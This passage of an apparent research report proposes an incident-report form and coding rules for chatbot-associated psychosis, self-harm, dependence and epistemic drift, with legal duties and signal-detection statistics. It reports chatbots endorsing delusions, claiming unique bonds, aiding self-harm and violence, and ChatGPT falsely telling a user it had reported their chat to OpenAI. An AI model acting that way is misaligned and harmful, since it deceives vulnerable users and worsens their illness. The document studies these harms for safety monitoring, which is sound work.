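Journalists often had part of the conversation but little medical evidence. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of 61 articles, and police or medical documents in only one. Only 4 of the 71 articles mentioned another possible explanation for the harm, and more than half did not report whether the person had a history of mental illness. A coder can therefore often identify the outcome and some of the chatbot's behavior from a news story, but will seldom find the person's baseline mental health or the other possible causes that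 a causality assessment needs.

### What clinicians and courts can add

Clinicians can supply much of that missing history, but the hospital studies in Nashville and Denmark could find only patients whose chatbot use someone had recorded. Even trials of digital treatments underreport adverse events, according to *Identifying, Monitoring, and Reporting Adverse Events in Digital Mental Health* (Gomez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues, 2026), which offers British researchers guidance on defining and monitoring such events. An ordinary clinic is likely to miss more than a trial does unless its staff routinely ask about chatbots.

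Courts can obtain both the medical history and the chat logs by ordering each side to produce them. But much of this evidence may never become public, because courts can seal it and cases such as Setzer's can settle. Regulators can also demand documents. In June 2026 several American states subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into user safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). Such an investigation could include cases in which nobody sued.

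### What OpenAI has counted

A company can search all its conversations, including those of people who never see a doctor or a lawyer. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated how often three kinds of warning sign appeared.

| Category | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
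| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

One person can appear in more than one row, so the rates cannot be added together. The rows also do not match the four incident categories. The first combines psychosis with mania, the second does not show whether anyone got worse, the third measures attachment instead of impaired control, and no row covers epistemic drift.

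OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such low rates considerably. To take an invented example, suppose 500 of a million users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 400 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of the other users, or about 300 people, the company would report about 700 users, or 0.07%, and more than 40% of them would be false positives.

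OpenAI also reported that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether the model's replies were desirable. They were not judging whether users were psychotic or suicidal, so this figure does not support the weekly rates. It is also not corrected for chance agreement. If clinicians had approved half the replies, it would correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.42 to 0.54.

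OpenAI's updates of February and May 2026 contain no new rates. The later one, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier conversations when there is a serious safety concern. These could help investigators follow a user's decline across several chats, but OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time.

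Companies find only the harms they look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators at first searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for self-harm or distress. A lack of company reports from that period is therefore no evidence that harm was rare. Companies also need staff to follow up on what they detect. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, reports a failure at the next step, in which a warning that should have reached the family did not.

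### Who has to report

The law does little to fill these gaps. The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring reports of the harms discussed here. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to a person's health, among other outcomes (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). A suicide or a psychosis that put someone in hospital could meet this definition. Dependence would qualify only if it seriously damaged the person's health, and epistemic drift only if it led to an act that seriously harmed health or property. According to DLA Piper, many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined.

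Freshfields explains that the Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, who report to a national authority. Most companion apps and general-purpose chatbots are not in that class. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has also postponed the high-risk rules. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas, such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by product safety laws, such as medical devices. The postponed rules include those that define which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 can have little practical effect before those dates.

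Article 55 matters more for products such as ChatGPT. Since August 2025 it has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission published a template for these reports that November, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither duty includes a requirement to publish or combine the reports.

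Both duties also depend on a judgement about cause. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, and a company that takes this view may decide that it has nothing to report. Drug companies have less room to do this, because a suspicion that the drug caused the harm is enough to require a report.

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which it defines by their ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. From 1 July 2027, their operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they have for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data without personal information. But the number of referrals measures help offered rather than harm, and it could rise because more users are in danger, detection has improved or the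 product has grown.

SB 53, another California law from 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. These include deaths or injuries after a loss of control over a model, and harm from catastrophic risks, which the law defines with thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. One user's psychosis or suicide after ordinary conversations would not normally qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, is similarly narrow.

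The FDA has the strongest reporting rules, but they apply only to medical devices, and a general-purpose chatbot that nobody markets for treatment usually isn't one. A manufacturer must report when information reasonably suggests that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or when a malfunction could do so if it happened again. Hospitals also have reporting duties. A psychiatric admission is not automatically a "serious injury", because the rule requires a threat to life, permanent damage or treatment to prevent permanent damage.

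| Duty | Psychosis | Self-harm escalation | Dependence and epistemic drift | Do the data become public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Only for high-risk systems, if health is seriously harmed | Only for high-risk systems, after death or serious harm | Rarely | No requirement |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Probably, if severe | Probably, after death or serious harm | Rarely | No requirement |
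| SB 243 | No | Only as a total of crisis referrals | No | Yes |
| SB 53 | No, in ordinary cases | No, in ordinary cases | No | Only in anonymised annual summaries |
| FDA device rules | Only for devices, if the injury is serious | Only for devices, after death or serious injury | Very rarely | Mostly, without patients' identities |

For most chatbots, then, a public database will have to keep relying on people who choose to report.

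### Consent, chat logs and fear of liability

Those people can sometimes provide the most useful evidence, a complete chat log. Allan Brooks let Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read his whole conversation about the mathematical theory. Fortune (2025) reports that Adler found details earlier accounts had missed, including that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had reported their conversation to OpenAI.

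Brooks had recovered and could consent to sharing his chat log, but other users may be unable to consent because they are still psychotic or have died. A sister who copies messages from her brother's phone may be trying to protect him, but she may also reveal his sexual history, his opinion of her and his friends' secrets. Database operators should therefore ask who agreed to share the log, and seek the user's consent when the user is well enough to give it.

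The King's College team kept the free-text accounts private but will consider requests for the coded data. An incident database could similarly let a few trained reviewers read the log and show the public only the codes, but outsiders could not then check the reviewers' work.

Companies can share what they learn from logs without releasing users' messages. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how real users discuss mental health, and Transluce used it to make its simulated conversations more realistic. This protects privacy better than publishing logs, but the company decides what outsiders learn, and outsiders cannot follow up on individual cases.

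A newer ChatGPT feature could lead to earlier reports. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that adults can nominate someone whom the company may notify if its software and trained reviewers detect a serious concern. That person might start keeping notes weeks before a crisis. But the user's consent to the notification doesn't cover a public incident report.

Fear of legal consequences gives each kind of reporter a reason to stay silent. A company that faces dozens of lawsuits may worry that a report will become evidence against it. The FDA's device rules partly address this by stating that a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm. A law on chatbot reporting could do the same, although lawyers might still use the facts in the report.

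American privacy law lets clinicians disclose patient information to the maker of an FDA-regulated product for safety monitoring without the patient's permission. A general-purpose chatbot is usually not such a product, so a clinician would generally need permission or have to remove everything that could identify the patient.

Users may fear losing a job, a professional licence or their children. Five of the 90 accounts from relatives and others in the King's College study mentioned losing custody of children. Anonymous reporting would reassure some of them, but it makes duplicates harder to detect and prevents editors from asking the follow-up questions that could move a case from Level 3 to Level 2.

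## One report form for overlapping harms

A man may become deluded, dependent on a chatbot and suicidal within the same month, and the evidence may come from his sister's message, a discharge letter and a chat log. A database needs a single form that can record all three harms and all three sources. Researchers have proposed several schemes for classifying chatbot harms, but each classifies them by a different criterion.

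### What the existing schemes sort

*Digital Adverse Events*, a preprint, takes its main idea from drug safety. It defines a digital adverse event as a negative outcome that follows the use of a digital system, whether or not the system caused it. Coders would describe each event on five axes: the kind of symptom, the presumed mechanism, the severity, the user's vulnerability and the features of the system. Recording these separately is sensible, but a coder who fills in the "presumed mechanism" has to guess at a cause, which the definition doesn't require, and none of the axes covers how good the evidence is.

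In *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024) surveyed 283 people who had lived with mental health problems and had been upset or harmed by a chatbot. They used the answers to list 19 chatbot behaviours, 21 psychological impacts and 15 personal contexts. One participant described a chatbot that gave potentially harmful diet plans to someone with an eating disorder. With three lists, a coder can record the advice, its effect and the person's illness separately. This matters because the same diet plan might not harm someone else. Many of the experiences were milder than anything an incident database would record. About half interfered with daily life, and a third had effects that lasted only a few days.

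*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) examines chatbot replies. The researchers started from 18 real cases, three each of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide, and had GPT-5 label the chatbot's action and the outcome in each. They turned these cases into 2,160 fictional scenarios and ran them on four models. Of the replies another model classified, it labelled 37% harmful, and software grouped those into fifteen failure patterns. The patterns could supply codes for a chatbot's conduct, but the users were simulated. The classifying model also wasn't given the earlier conversation, so it would have missed harm that builds up over many messages.

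Steenstra and Bickmore (2025), in *A Risk Taxonomy for Evaluating AI-Powered Psychotherapy Agents*, sort risks by urgency. An "immediate risk", such as a suicide plan or acute psychosis, needs action at once. A "potential risk" is a change for the worse, such as growing hopelessness or a loss of trust in the AI therapist. This distinction suits software that has to decide during a conversation whether to call for help, but an incident report usually arrives long after that decision. Their use of each user's own earlier state as a baseline is more helpful. They chose it because their interviews with ten psychology professionals and a lawyer suggested that risk factors vary from person to person.

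*Every Way In* sorts harms by cause. It lists eight established causes of psychosis, including drugs, sleep loss, isolation, chronic stress and medical treatment gone wrong, and argues that AI systems can or soon will reproduce all of them. On this view, "AI-induced psychosis" is at least eight different problems that need different remedies.

The case of Ms A, the young woman who came to believe that her dead brother had left an AI copy of himself, would look quite different under each scheme.

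| Scheme | Probable description of Ms A |
|---|---|
| *Digital Adverse Events* | A severe psychotic episode in a sleepless, grieving user of an agreeable chatbot, by a mechanism the coder has to guess |
| Chandra and colleagues | Behaviour: reassured her that she was not crazy. Impact: lost touch with reality. Context: her brother's death |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Action: supported the idea of digital resurrection. Outcome: delusions and a hospital admission |
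| Steenstra and Bickmore | Immediate risk, because of acute psychosis |
| *Every Way In* | Psychosis from sleep loss, from the chatbot acting like a drug, or from both |

A coder could fill in most of these rows from the published case report. But choosing a route for the last row would require the coder to settle a question that the patient's doctors left open. Sleep loss, isolation and drug use are still worth recording, but as facts about the case, not as its category.

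### When one list mixes symptoms, causes and outcomes

Other schemes put everything in a single list. In Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), Frances and Ramos collect examples under 13 headings. Some headings name outcomes ("suicide") or symptoms ("grandiose ideation"), while others name chatbot behaviors ("sexual harassment") or age groups ("seniors"). The article works as the warning it was meant to be, but its headings can't be used to count cases because they overlap. A 15-year-old who injured himself during a grandiose delusion would fit four of them: self-harm, psychosis, grandiose ideation, and children and adolescents.

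Markham, Remfry and colleagues also sort harms into 13 groups in *A broad taxonomy of AI chatbot harms caused to individual users*. "Emotional manipulation" describes the chatbot's conduct, "overdependency and addiction" describes the user's condition, and "physical or psychological harm" could cover the result of almost any other group. All three would apply if a manipulative chatbot made a user dependent and miserable.

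Three sources seem to have put Alexander Taylor's case under different headings. The AI Incident Database's classifier put incident 1106, which includes his death, under overreliance. Psychiatric Times lists what appears to be his case under "violent impulses". Archiwaranguprok and colleagues apparently used it as one of their homicide cases, although they describe aggression towards his family and the police rather than a killing.

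Mixed lists can also produce false trends. Suppose a database receives reports on 100 deluded users in each of two years, and 10 die by suicide in the first year and 30 in the second. If editors file each case once, under its worst feature, the count for psychosis falls from 90 to 70, even though the number of deluded users stayed the same.

### The form

The form below gives each kind of fact its own field. Most of its parts come from systems that have been in use for years, but the combination is new and nobody has tested it yet.

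| Field | What the coder enters | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| People and event | Who used the chatbot, who came to harm, and one event number for every story and lawsuit about it | The AI Incident Database's practice of attaching many documents to one incident |
| Clinical phenomenon | Any that apply: the four categories, mania, an eating disorder, another condition, none, or unclassified | The four case definitions, and the version of C-CASA that allowed two codes for one child |
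| Outcome and seriousness | Death, hospital admission, self-injury, harm to others, stopped treatment, or loss of work, schooling or money | Drug regulators' criteria for a serious event, with social losses added |
| Chatbot conduct | Each kind of conduct, its date, who alleges it and who disputes it | DelusionEval (described below) and the lawsuits |
| Causal grade | A separate grade for each event, with the other possible causes | The WHO-UMC system |
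| Exposure and model version | Product, version, settings, dates and hours of use | The product, dose and date fields in drug reports |
| Evidence and certainty | The sources, who agreed to share them, and a level from 1 to 5 for each phenomenon | The Brighton Collaboration's levels |

Every field also has the options "reported as absent" and "not mentioned", so that readers don't mistake missing details in a short news story for evidence of good health.

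The form needs separate entries for the person who used the chatbot and the person who was harmed, because they are not always the same. Someone filing a drug report can usually assume that the patient took the drug, but a deluded chatbot user may hurt a relative who has never used the chatbot.

### Coding what the chatbot did

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) has the best available codes for chatbot conduct. It uses 589 excerpts from real conversations involving 18 users who had experienced delusions. Each tested model received the conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply, and another model checked that reply for a particular behaviour. The 16 behaviours fall into five groups.

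| Group | Codes to keep on an incident form | Codes to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives the user or their ideas grand significance; explains away contrary evidence; claims that others admire the user | Praises the user; summarises what the user wrote |
| Delusional content | Endorses a delusion; claims to be sentient; claims abilities it lacks | Uses mystical themes |
| Relationship | Expresses romantic interest; claims a unique bond | Expresses friendship |
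| Facilitates harm | Helps with self-harm; helps with violence | |
| Discourages harm | Discourages self-harm; discourages violence | |

The codes in the right-hand column are too common to be very useful. For example, GPT-5.4 praised the user in 62% of the replies checked for praise and used mystical themes in 41% of those checked for them, but it endorsed a delusion in only about 1%. Robins removed constipation from the list of depressive symptoms for a similar reason.

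An incident form also needs to list conduct that these codes do not cover well. Cases already in the databases suggest several additions: encouraging self-harm, discouraging contact with other people, advising someone to stop treatment, posing as a human, sexual conversation with a child, missing a warning, and recommending outside help. The form should also have an "other" box. Mehta and colleagues argue that recovering from a harmful reply is a different ability from avoiding one, so coders should note whether the chatbot later corrected itself.

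Coders will not always agree on these codes. On the 16 behaviours, kappa between the judging model and human raters was 0.51. In the earlier chat-log study that produced the codes, Moore and colleagues report a kappa of 0.61 among human raters, who could read the messages. Coders who have only a few sentences quoted in a newspaper will probably agree less.

*DelusionEval* also gives good reasons to record more than a product's name. Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, 50% of its replies showed delusional behaviours, compared with 86% in the original transcripts. Much of the gap arises because they had picked conversations in which the first reply was harmful. But the original users may also have had a different version of GPT-4o, hidden instructions from the company, or a memory of earlier chats. The form therefore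 has fields for the date, the app and whether memory was on. The length of the conversation also matters. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30% of its replies, and in 41% when the researchers added 350 messages before the conversation.

### A short decision procedure

Coders need rules for the cases in which harms overlap. These steps should cover most of them:

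1. **Separate the people and events.** Two lawsuits over one death are one event. A trend story about forty users is not a case unless it describes someone individually.
2. **Code what the account supports.** Check it against the definition of each phenomenon and mark every one that it meets. If a required fact is missing, enter "undetermined".
3. **Never infer psychosis from a strange belief alone.** Look for what happened when somebody disagreed, whether a community shares the belief, and what the belief did to the person's life.
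4. **If the account establishes a delusion, leave out epistemic drift.** The other phenomena can all appear together.
5. **Enter the outcome separately.** A death does not remove any earlier code.
6. **Grade the certainty of each phenomenon and the cause of each event.**
7. **If nothing fits, enter "unclassified"** and describe the harm in a sentence.

The third rule has a precedent in the chat-log study. Moore and colleagues counted a message as delusional only if it showed signs of real belief in something impossible or extremely implausible. They excluded fiction, jokes, talk about other people's delusions, and common beliefs such as astrology and the major religions, even where those beliefs might be false.

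The rule also applies to plausible beliefs. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions that her husband was abusive and meant to leave her with nothing, then gave her a plan to murder him. Some husbands do behave this way, and "delusions" is the claimant's word, so a coder would need to know why the belief was false and how she reacted to evidence against it.

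*You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a case that shows why the fifth rule is necessary. A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT stoked the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who later died by suicide. If the database recorded only her death, someone searching for cases of chatbot-associated psychosis would never find hers. An investigator might also look only at how the chatbot handled talk of suicide, even though its replies about prophecy may have mattered more.

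### Stein-Erik Soelberg

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself. This is the case the OECD's monitor merged with a teenager's suicide. Adams's heirs are suing OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). Greenwich Free Press' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Intensified Old Greenwich Man's Delusions* reports that in the days before the deaths he posted Instagram videos in which he appeared to scroll through ChatGPT's replies about him.

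| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| People and event | User: Soelberg. Also harmed: Adams, 83. One event |
| Clinical phenomenon | Chatbot-associated psychosis, Level 3. Self-harm escalation, undetermined |
| Outcome and seriousness | Two deaths, one by homicide and one by suicide. Serious |
| Chatbot conduct | Endorsed a delusion (her heirs allege this). Missed a warning (his estate alleges this) |
| Causal grade | Conditional, entered separately for the delusions, the killing and the suicide |
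| Exposure and model version | ChatGPT, in use shortly before the deaths. Version, settings and hours to come from the logs |
| Evidence and certainty | Two legal complaints, police statements and his own posts |

The psychosis code is only at Level 3 because most of the evidence for it comes from the complaints. The posts directly record some of the replies. Medical records or full logs could raise the level. Self-harm escalation stays "undetermined" until evidence shows that his suicidal thinking began earlier.

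"Conditional" is the right grade while the lawsuits may still produce logs. If they never do, the grade for the delusions could be "possible" at most. Hawkinson (2025) reports a history of mental health struggles, and Greenwich Free Press mentions earlier arrests, including one for drink-driving in February 2025, so an assessor would have to consider previous illness and alcohol. The killing needs its own grade because a chatbot could worsen a man's paranoia without directing it at anyone. Logs in which ChatGPT was the first to cast suspicion on his mother would be much stronger evidence of its role in her death than logs in which it agreed with vague fears of being watched.

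The event could easily appear in a database twice. Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut* announced a second suit in December 2025, on behalf of Soelberg's estate. Soelberg, the killer in the first suit, is a victim in this one. Both descriptions can be true, and the form can record both under one event number.

### A teenager with two harms

An invented case shows how the form handles harms that follow one another. A father reports what happened to his 15-year-old daughter and sends dated screenshots, a letter from her school and another from a hospital.

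| Month | What happened | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| September | She talks to a companion chatbot until about three most nights | Exposure |
| October and November | She deletes the app twice and reinstalls it the next day. She also falls out with her two closest friends | Dependence: impaired control. Another possible cause |
| December | The school warns her about missed mornings, and she carries on | Dependence: damage, and use that continues |
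| January | She tells the chatbot that she is thinking about hurting herself, and it urges her to tell her mother | Self-harm: earlier point. Conduct: recommended outside help |
| February | It tells her that nobody understands her as it does. A week later she injures herself, and a hospital treats her and sends her home | Conduct: claimed a unique bond. Self-harm: later point |

Her case meets both definitions, but the evidence for self-harm escalation is stronger. The screenshots and the hospital letter document every fact that definition requires, which puts it at Level 1. Dependence is at Level 2 because her father's account is the only evidence that she deleted and reinstalled the app. She told the hospital that she had not wanted to die, so the outcome is self-injury without suicidal intent.

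Drug regulators would probably not call her injury serious, since the hospital did not admit her and her life was never in danger. That is why the outcome field also covers schooling. Both causal grades would be "possible", because losing her friends might explain both the long nights and the injury. The form has no box for whether the dependence led to the self-harm, but it records the dates, so a researcher with many such cases could study the order of events. If a coder had entered only "self-harm", the record would have omitted the autumn and the months when someone might have helped her most easily.

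### What falls outside the four categories

**Eating disorders** are the largest gap. They were the main problem for five of the 38 patients in the Danish hospital study, compared with six for suicidality and self-harm. Psychiatric Times describes dozens of pro-anorexia characters on Character.AI, some posing as weight-loss coaches, that recommended starvation diets and warned teenagers against seeking professional help. The form has a box for eating disorders but no case definition yet. A reasonable definition would require restricted eating, purging or similar behavior that began or worsened during chatbot use, along with messages about food, weight or exercise. If reports keep arriving, eating disorders should become the fifth category.

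**Mania** also has its own box, partly because coders might otherwise record it as psychosis. In *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, Carroll (2026) reports on a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking and behaviour before he attempted suicide. A coder would record mania and the suicide attempt. They would also record self-harm escalation if the account included a dated point before the attempt and showed that he and the chatbot had discussed his distress. The allegation as reported does not establish a delusion.

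Violence is an outcome, and people commit it for many reasons besides illness. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers a widow's claim that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University attack that killed her husband. The coder should enter "none" for the clinical phenomenon unless an account shows that the gunman had one. The shooting still belongs in an incident database, but as misuse rather than a mental health harm. The conduct codes remain useful in such cases. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, the chatbot discouraged violence after only about 17% of the messages in which users expressed violent thoughts.

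Stopped treatment can be the most dangerous part of a case even when nobody has a mental illness. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* reports a suit over the death of Bowen Wan. Her parents allege that ChatGPT helped her reduce her epilepsy medicine to zero, a claim no court has tested. The case would count as epistemic drift only if the record showed that her standards for judging medical evidence had loosened over time. Otherwise the coder enters "none" for the phenomenon, "stopped treatment" and "death" as outcomes, and the alleged advice as conduct.

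"Unclassified" is for psychological harms that are described in too little detail to name or that nobody anticipated. Editors should reread these entries every few months and add a new box to the list if a dozen of them describe the same thing.

### Is the form too long?

A grieving father will not fill in seven fields with several entries each, and he should not have to. Reporters of side effects write "queasy" and leave the dictionary to the coder. A chatbot reporter could likewise answer six questions in ordinary words:

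- What happened, and when?
- What was the person like before?
- Which chatbot did they use, and roughly how much?
- What did it write that worried you?
- What happened when someone disagreed with them or tried to stop them?
- What else was going on, such as illness, drugs, lost sleep or a bereavement?

Coders then have to deal with the form's length, which is still a problem for databases with few paid staff. These databases could code every report for phenomenon, outcome, product and certainty, and complete the remaining fields only for deaths, hospital admissions and cases that come with logs. They would have less information about conduct in the milder cases, but a short record completed consistently is better than a long one completed only when coders have time.

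### Are four categories premature?

Critics could reasonably object that nobody has shown any of the four to be a distinct condition. A published list also influences what people notice. If a form has a box for psychosis but none for social withdrawal, reporters will mention withdrawal less often and it will seem rare. For this sort of reason, *Digital Adverse Events* treats psychosis as one part of a broader spectrum that also includes withdrawal and unhealthy beliefs about a chatbot's humanity.

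Without these categories, however, editors would still use the vaguer ones they already have, such as "overreliance" and "psychological". The form also limits the damage a bad category can do, because it keeps the original account on file and later researchers can recode it, as the Columbia team did with the antidepressant trials.

The objection is stronger for some of the four harms than for others. Self-harm escalation is based on outcomes that trained raters have classified reliably for two decades. Psychosis is an established clinical concept, even if its link with chatbots is uncertain. The criteria for dependence come from a disputed diagnosis, and epistemic drift has hardly any track record. Cautious database operators could start with self-harm escalation and psychosis, and treat dependence and drift as experimental until they had tested them.

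### A pilot with two raters

The test would need two coders, about 240 reports and a few weeks. The coders would use the first 40 reports to practice and to revise the rules. Moore and colleagues started with 53 codes and cut them to 28 over three rounds of trial and revision, so the form will probably change too. The coders would then classify the other 200 reports with the final rules, because agreement on the reports they used to write those rules would overstate the form's reliability.

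Coders' practice should include borderline replies. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), research assistants graded how chatbots responded to deluded users. ChatGPT's "fancy language" made one assistant think at first that it was reinforcing a delusion, but on rereading, the assistant found that it kept repeating the same content. Another noted that a model had separated the possible from the impossible but kept entertaining the user's ideas. Coders who have debated a few such examples will be less likely to judge a reply by its tone.

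The 200 test reports should mix news stories, relatives' accounts, clinical case reports and legal complaints. Some should describe heavy but harmless use, religious belief or fiction. An assistant removes the original labels, and the two coders work separately. The assistant then calculates their agreement before a third person settles disagreements for the final record.

Each phenomenon should appear in roughly 30% of the reports, which is far more often than in real life. Suppose both coders find psychosis in 30% of them and agree on 174 of the 200, or 87%. Chance agreement is then 0.58 and kappa is 0.69. An approximate formula for its standard error is:

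√[Pₒ(1 − Pₒ) / (n(1 − Pₑ)²)]

With 200 reports, the standard error is 0.057, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.80. If only 4% of the reports described psychosis, the same kappa would have an interval from about 0.41 to 0.97, which would be almost useless for deciding whether to keep the category. However, the richer sample may make agreement look better than it would in daily work, where most reports don't describe psychosis and the few that do are often vague. The coders should therefore repeat the exercise later with an ordinary month's reports.

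The organisers should decide how they will act on the results before they see them. For example, they could keep a category whose kappa is at least 0.6, rewrite one between 0.4 and 0.6, and merge or drop anything lower. These cut-offs are as provisional as Cassidy's six symptoms. The same test should cover the conduct codes and the causal grades. The coders should also time themselves, since volunteers will not keep using a form that takes two hours per report.

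Agreement would show only that the form is usable. To test whether it is also useful, the organisers could give safety staff at a chatbot company the completed forms for 20 cases, without the accounts, and ask what they would investigate first. Other staff would answer the same question using only the cases' existing database labels. An expert who had read the full accounts could then judge which answers pointed to the right part of the product.

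## When a pile of reports becomes a signal

Suppose that after two years the database has 200 reports about one chatbot and 20 about another. The first chatbot may be more dangerous, or it may just have ten times as many users. Drug regulators often face the same problem, because a database of spontaneous reports does not show how many people took each medicine. They deal with this by comparing reports with other reports.

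### The two-by-two table

Disproportionality analysis checks whether an event makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of all other products' reports. If a chatbot's user base doubles, its reports of psychosis and of everything else should both roughly double, so psychosis should remain about the same share of the total.

Here is an invented database of 2,000 chatbot reports.

| | Psychosis | Any other event | Total |
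|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 30 (*a*) | 170 (*b*) | 200 |
| All other chatbots | 90 (*c*) | 1,710 (*d*) | 1,800 |

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, give the formulas for the two simplest measures. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the two shares:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

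Psychosis makes up 15% of the reports on chatbot X and 5% of the others, so the PRR is 3.0. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = ad / bc

Here it is (30 × 1,710) / (170 × 90), or about 3.4. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a study of two cancer drugs, uses the standard formula for its 95% confidence interval:

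exp[ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

For chatbot X, the interval runs from 2.2 to 5.2. A common rule requires at least three reports and a lower limit above 1, and chatbot X easily meets both conditions.

Cutroneo and colleagues call such a result a "signal of disproportionate reporting". It becomes a signal in the full sense only after someone has read the cases and found the link plausible. They also warn against treating the ratio as a measure of risk. A PRR of 3.0 doesn't necessarily mean that Chatbot X's users are three times as likely to become psychotic as users of other chatbots. If Chatbot X's developer fixed a privacy fault and its 170 other reports fell to 85, the PRR would rise from 3.0 to 5.2 without anyone else becoming ill.

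### How a merged category hides a signal

Suppose the editors had filed both psychosis and dependence under "overreliance". No report in the invented database describes both harms.

| Category | Chatbot X | Other chatbots | PRR | ROR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | 30 of 200 (15%) | 90 of 1,800 (5%) | 3.0 | 3.4 (2.2 to 5.2) |
| Dependence | 20 of 200 (10%) | 360 of 1,800 (20%) | 0.5 | 0.4 (0.3 to 0.7) |
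| Both merged | 50 of 200 (25%) | 450 of 1,800 (25%) | 1.0 | 1.0 (0.7 to 1.4) |

The merged category shows no signal, so an analyst who had only that category would have no reason to look at chatbot X, even though reports of psychosis involving it are three times as common as expected.

Chatbot X's low share of dependence reports doesn't show that it protects people from dependence. Its many psychosis reports reduce the share of every other harm, and its dependent users may be less inclined to report.

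Splitting the 30 psychosis reports evenly among 15 kinds of delusion would also hide the signal, because each kind would have only two reports, below the usual minimum of three.

### Duplicates, publicity and masking

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it, and then the database has to pick up the report and accept it as within scope. If half the cases passed each filter, only one in 64 would enter the database. These losses matter more because they vary by product and by type of harm.

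Duplicate reports can make a few patients look like a signal. If 20 of chatbot X's 30 psychosis reports were news stories about the same two patients, removing the extra copies would leave 12 reports. The ROR would fall to 1.3, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.5, and chatbot X would no longer stand out. Drug databases have this problem too. Cutroneo and colleagues note that no method reliably finds every duplicate, so they advise analysts to check the individual cases by eye.

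Publicity makes people report an event they would otherwise have ignored or blamed on something else. After one cholesterol drug left the market because it damaged muscles, reports of muscle damage also rose for related drugs. A lawsuit against one chatbot company could similarly prompt reports about its competitors.

Analysts can recalculate the ratio each month and check whether it jumps after a famous story. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) goes further with a model that uses Google search data to correct for public attention and includes estimates of exposure and reporting delay. But people also search more when harm is increasing, so this correction could remove part of a true signal.

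Masking has the opposite effect. When one product supplies a very large number of reports of an event, the event looks common across all products, and a smaller product with the same problem no longer stands out. Suppose deaths make up 20% of the reports on a small companion app, 30% of 1,000 reports on ChatGPT and 5% of 960 reports on all other products. Compared with ChatGPT and the other products combined, the app has a PRR of only 1.1. Without ChatGPT in the comparison, its PRR is 4.

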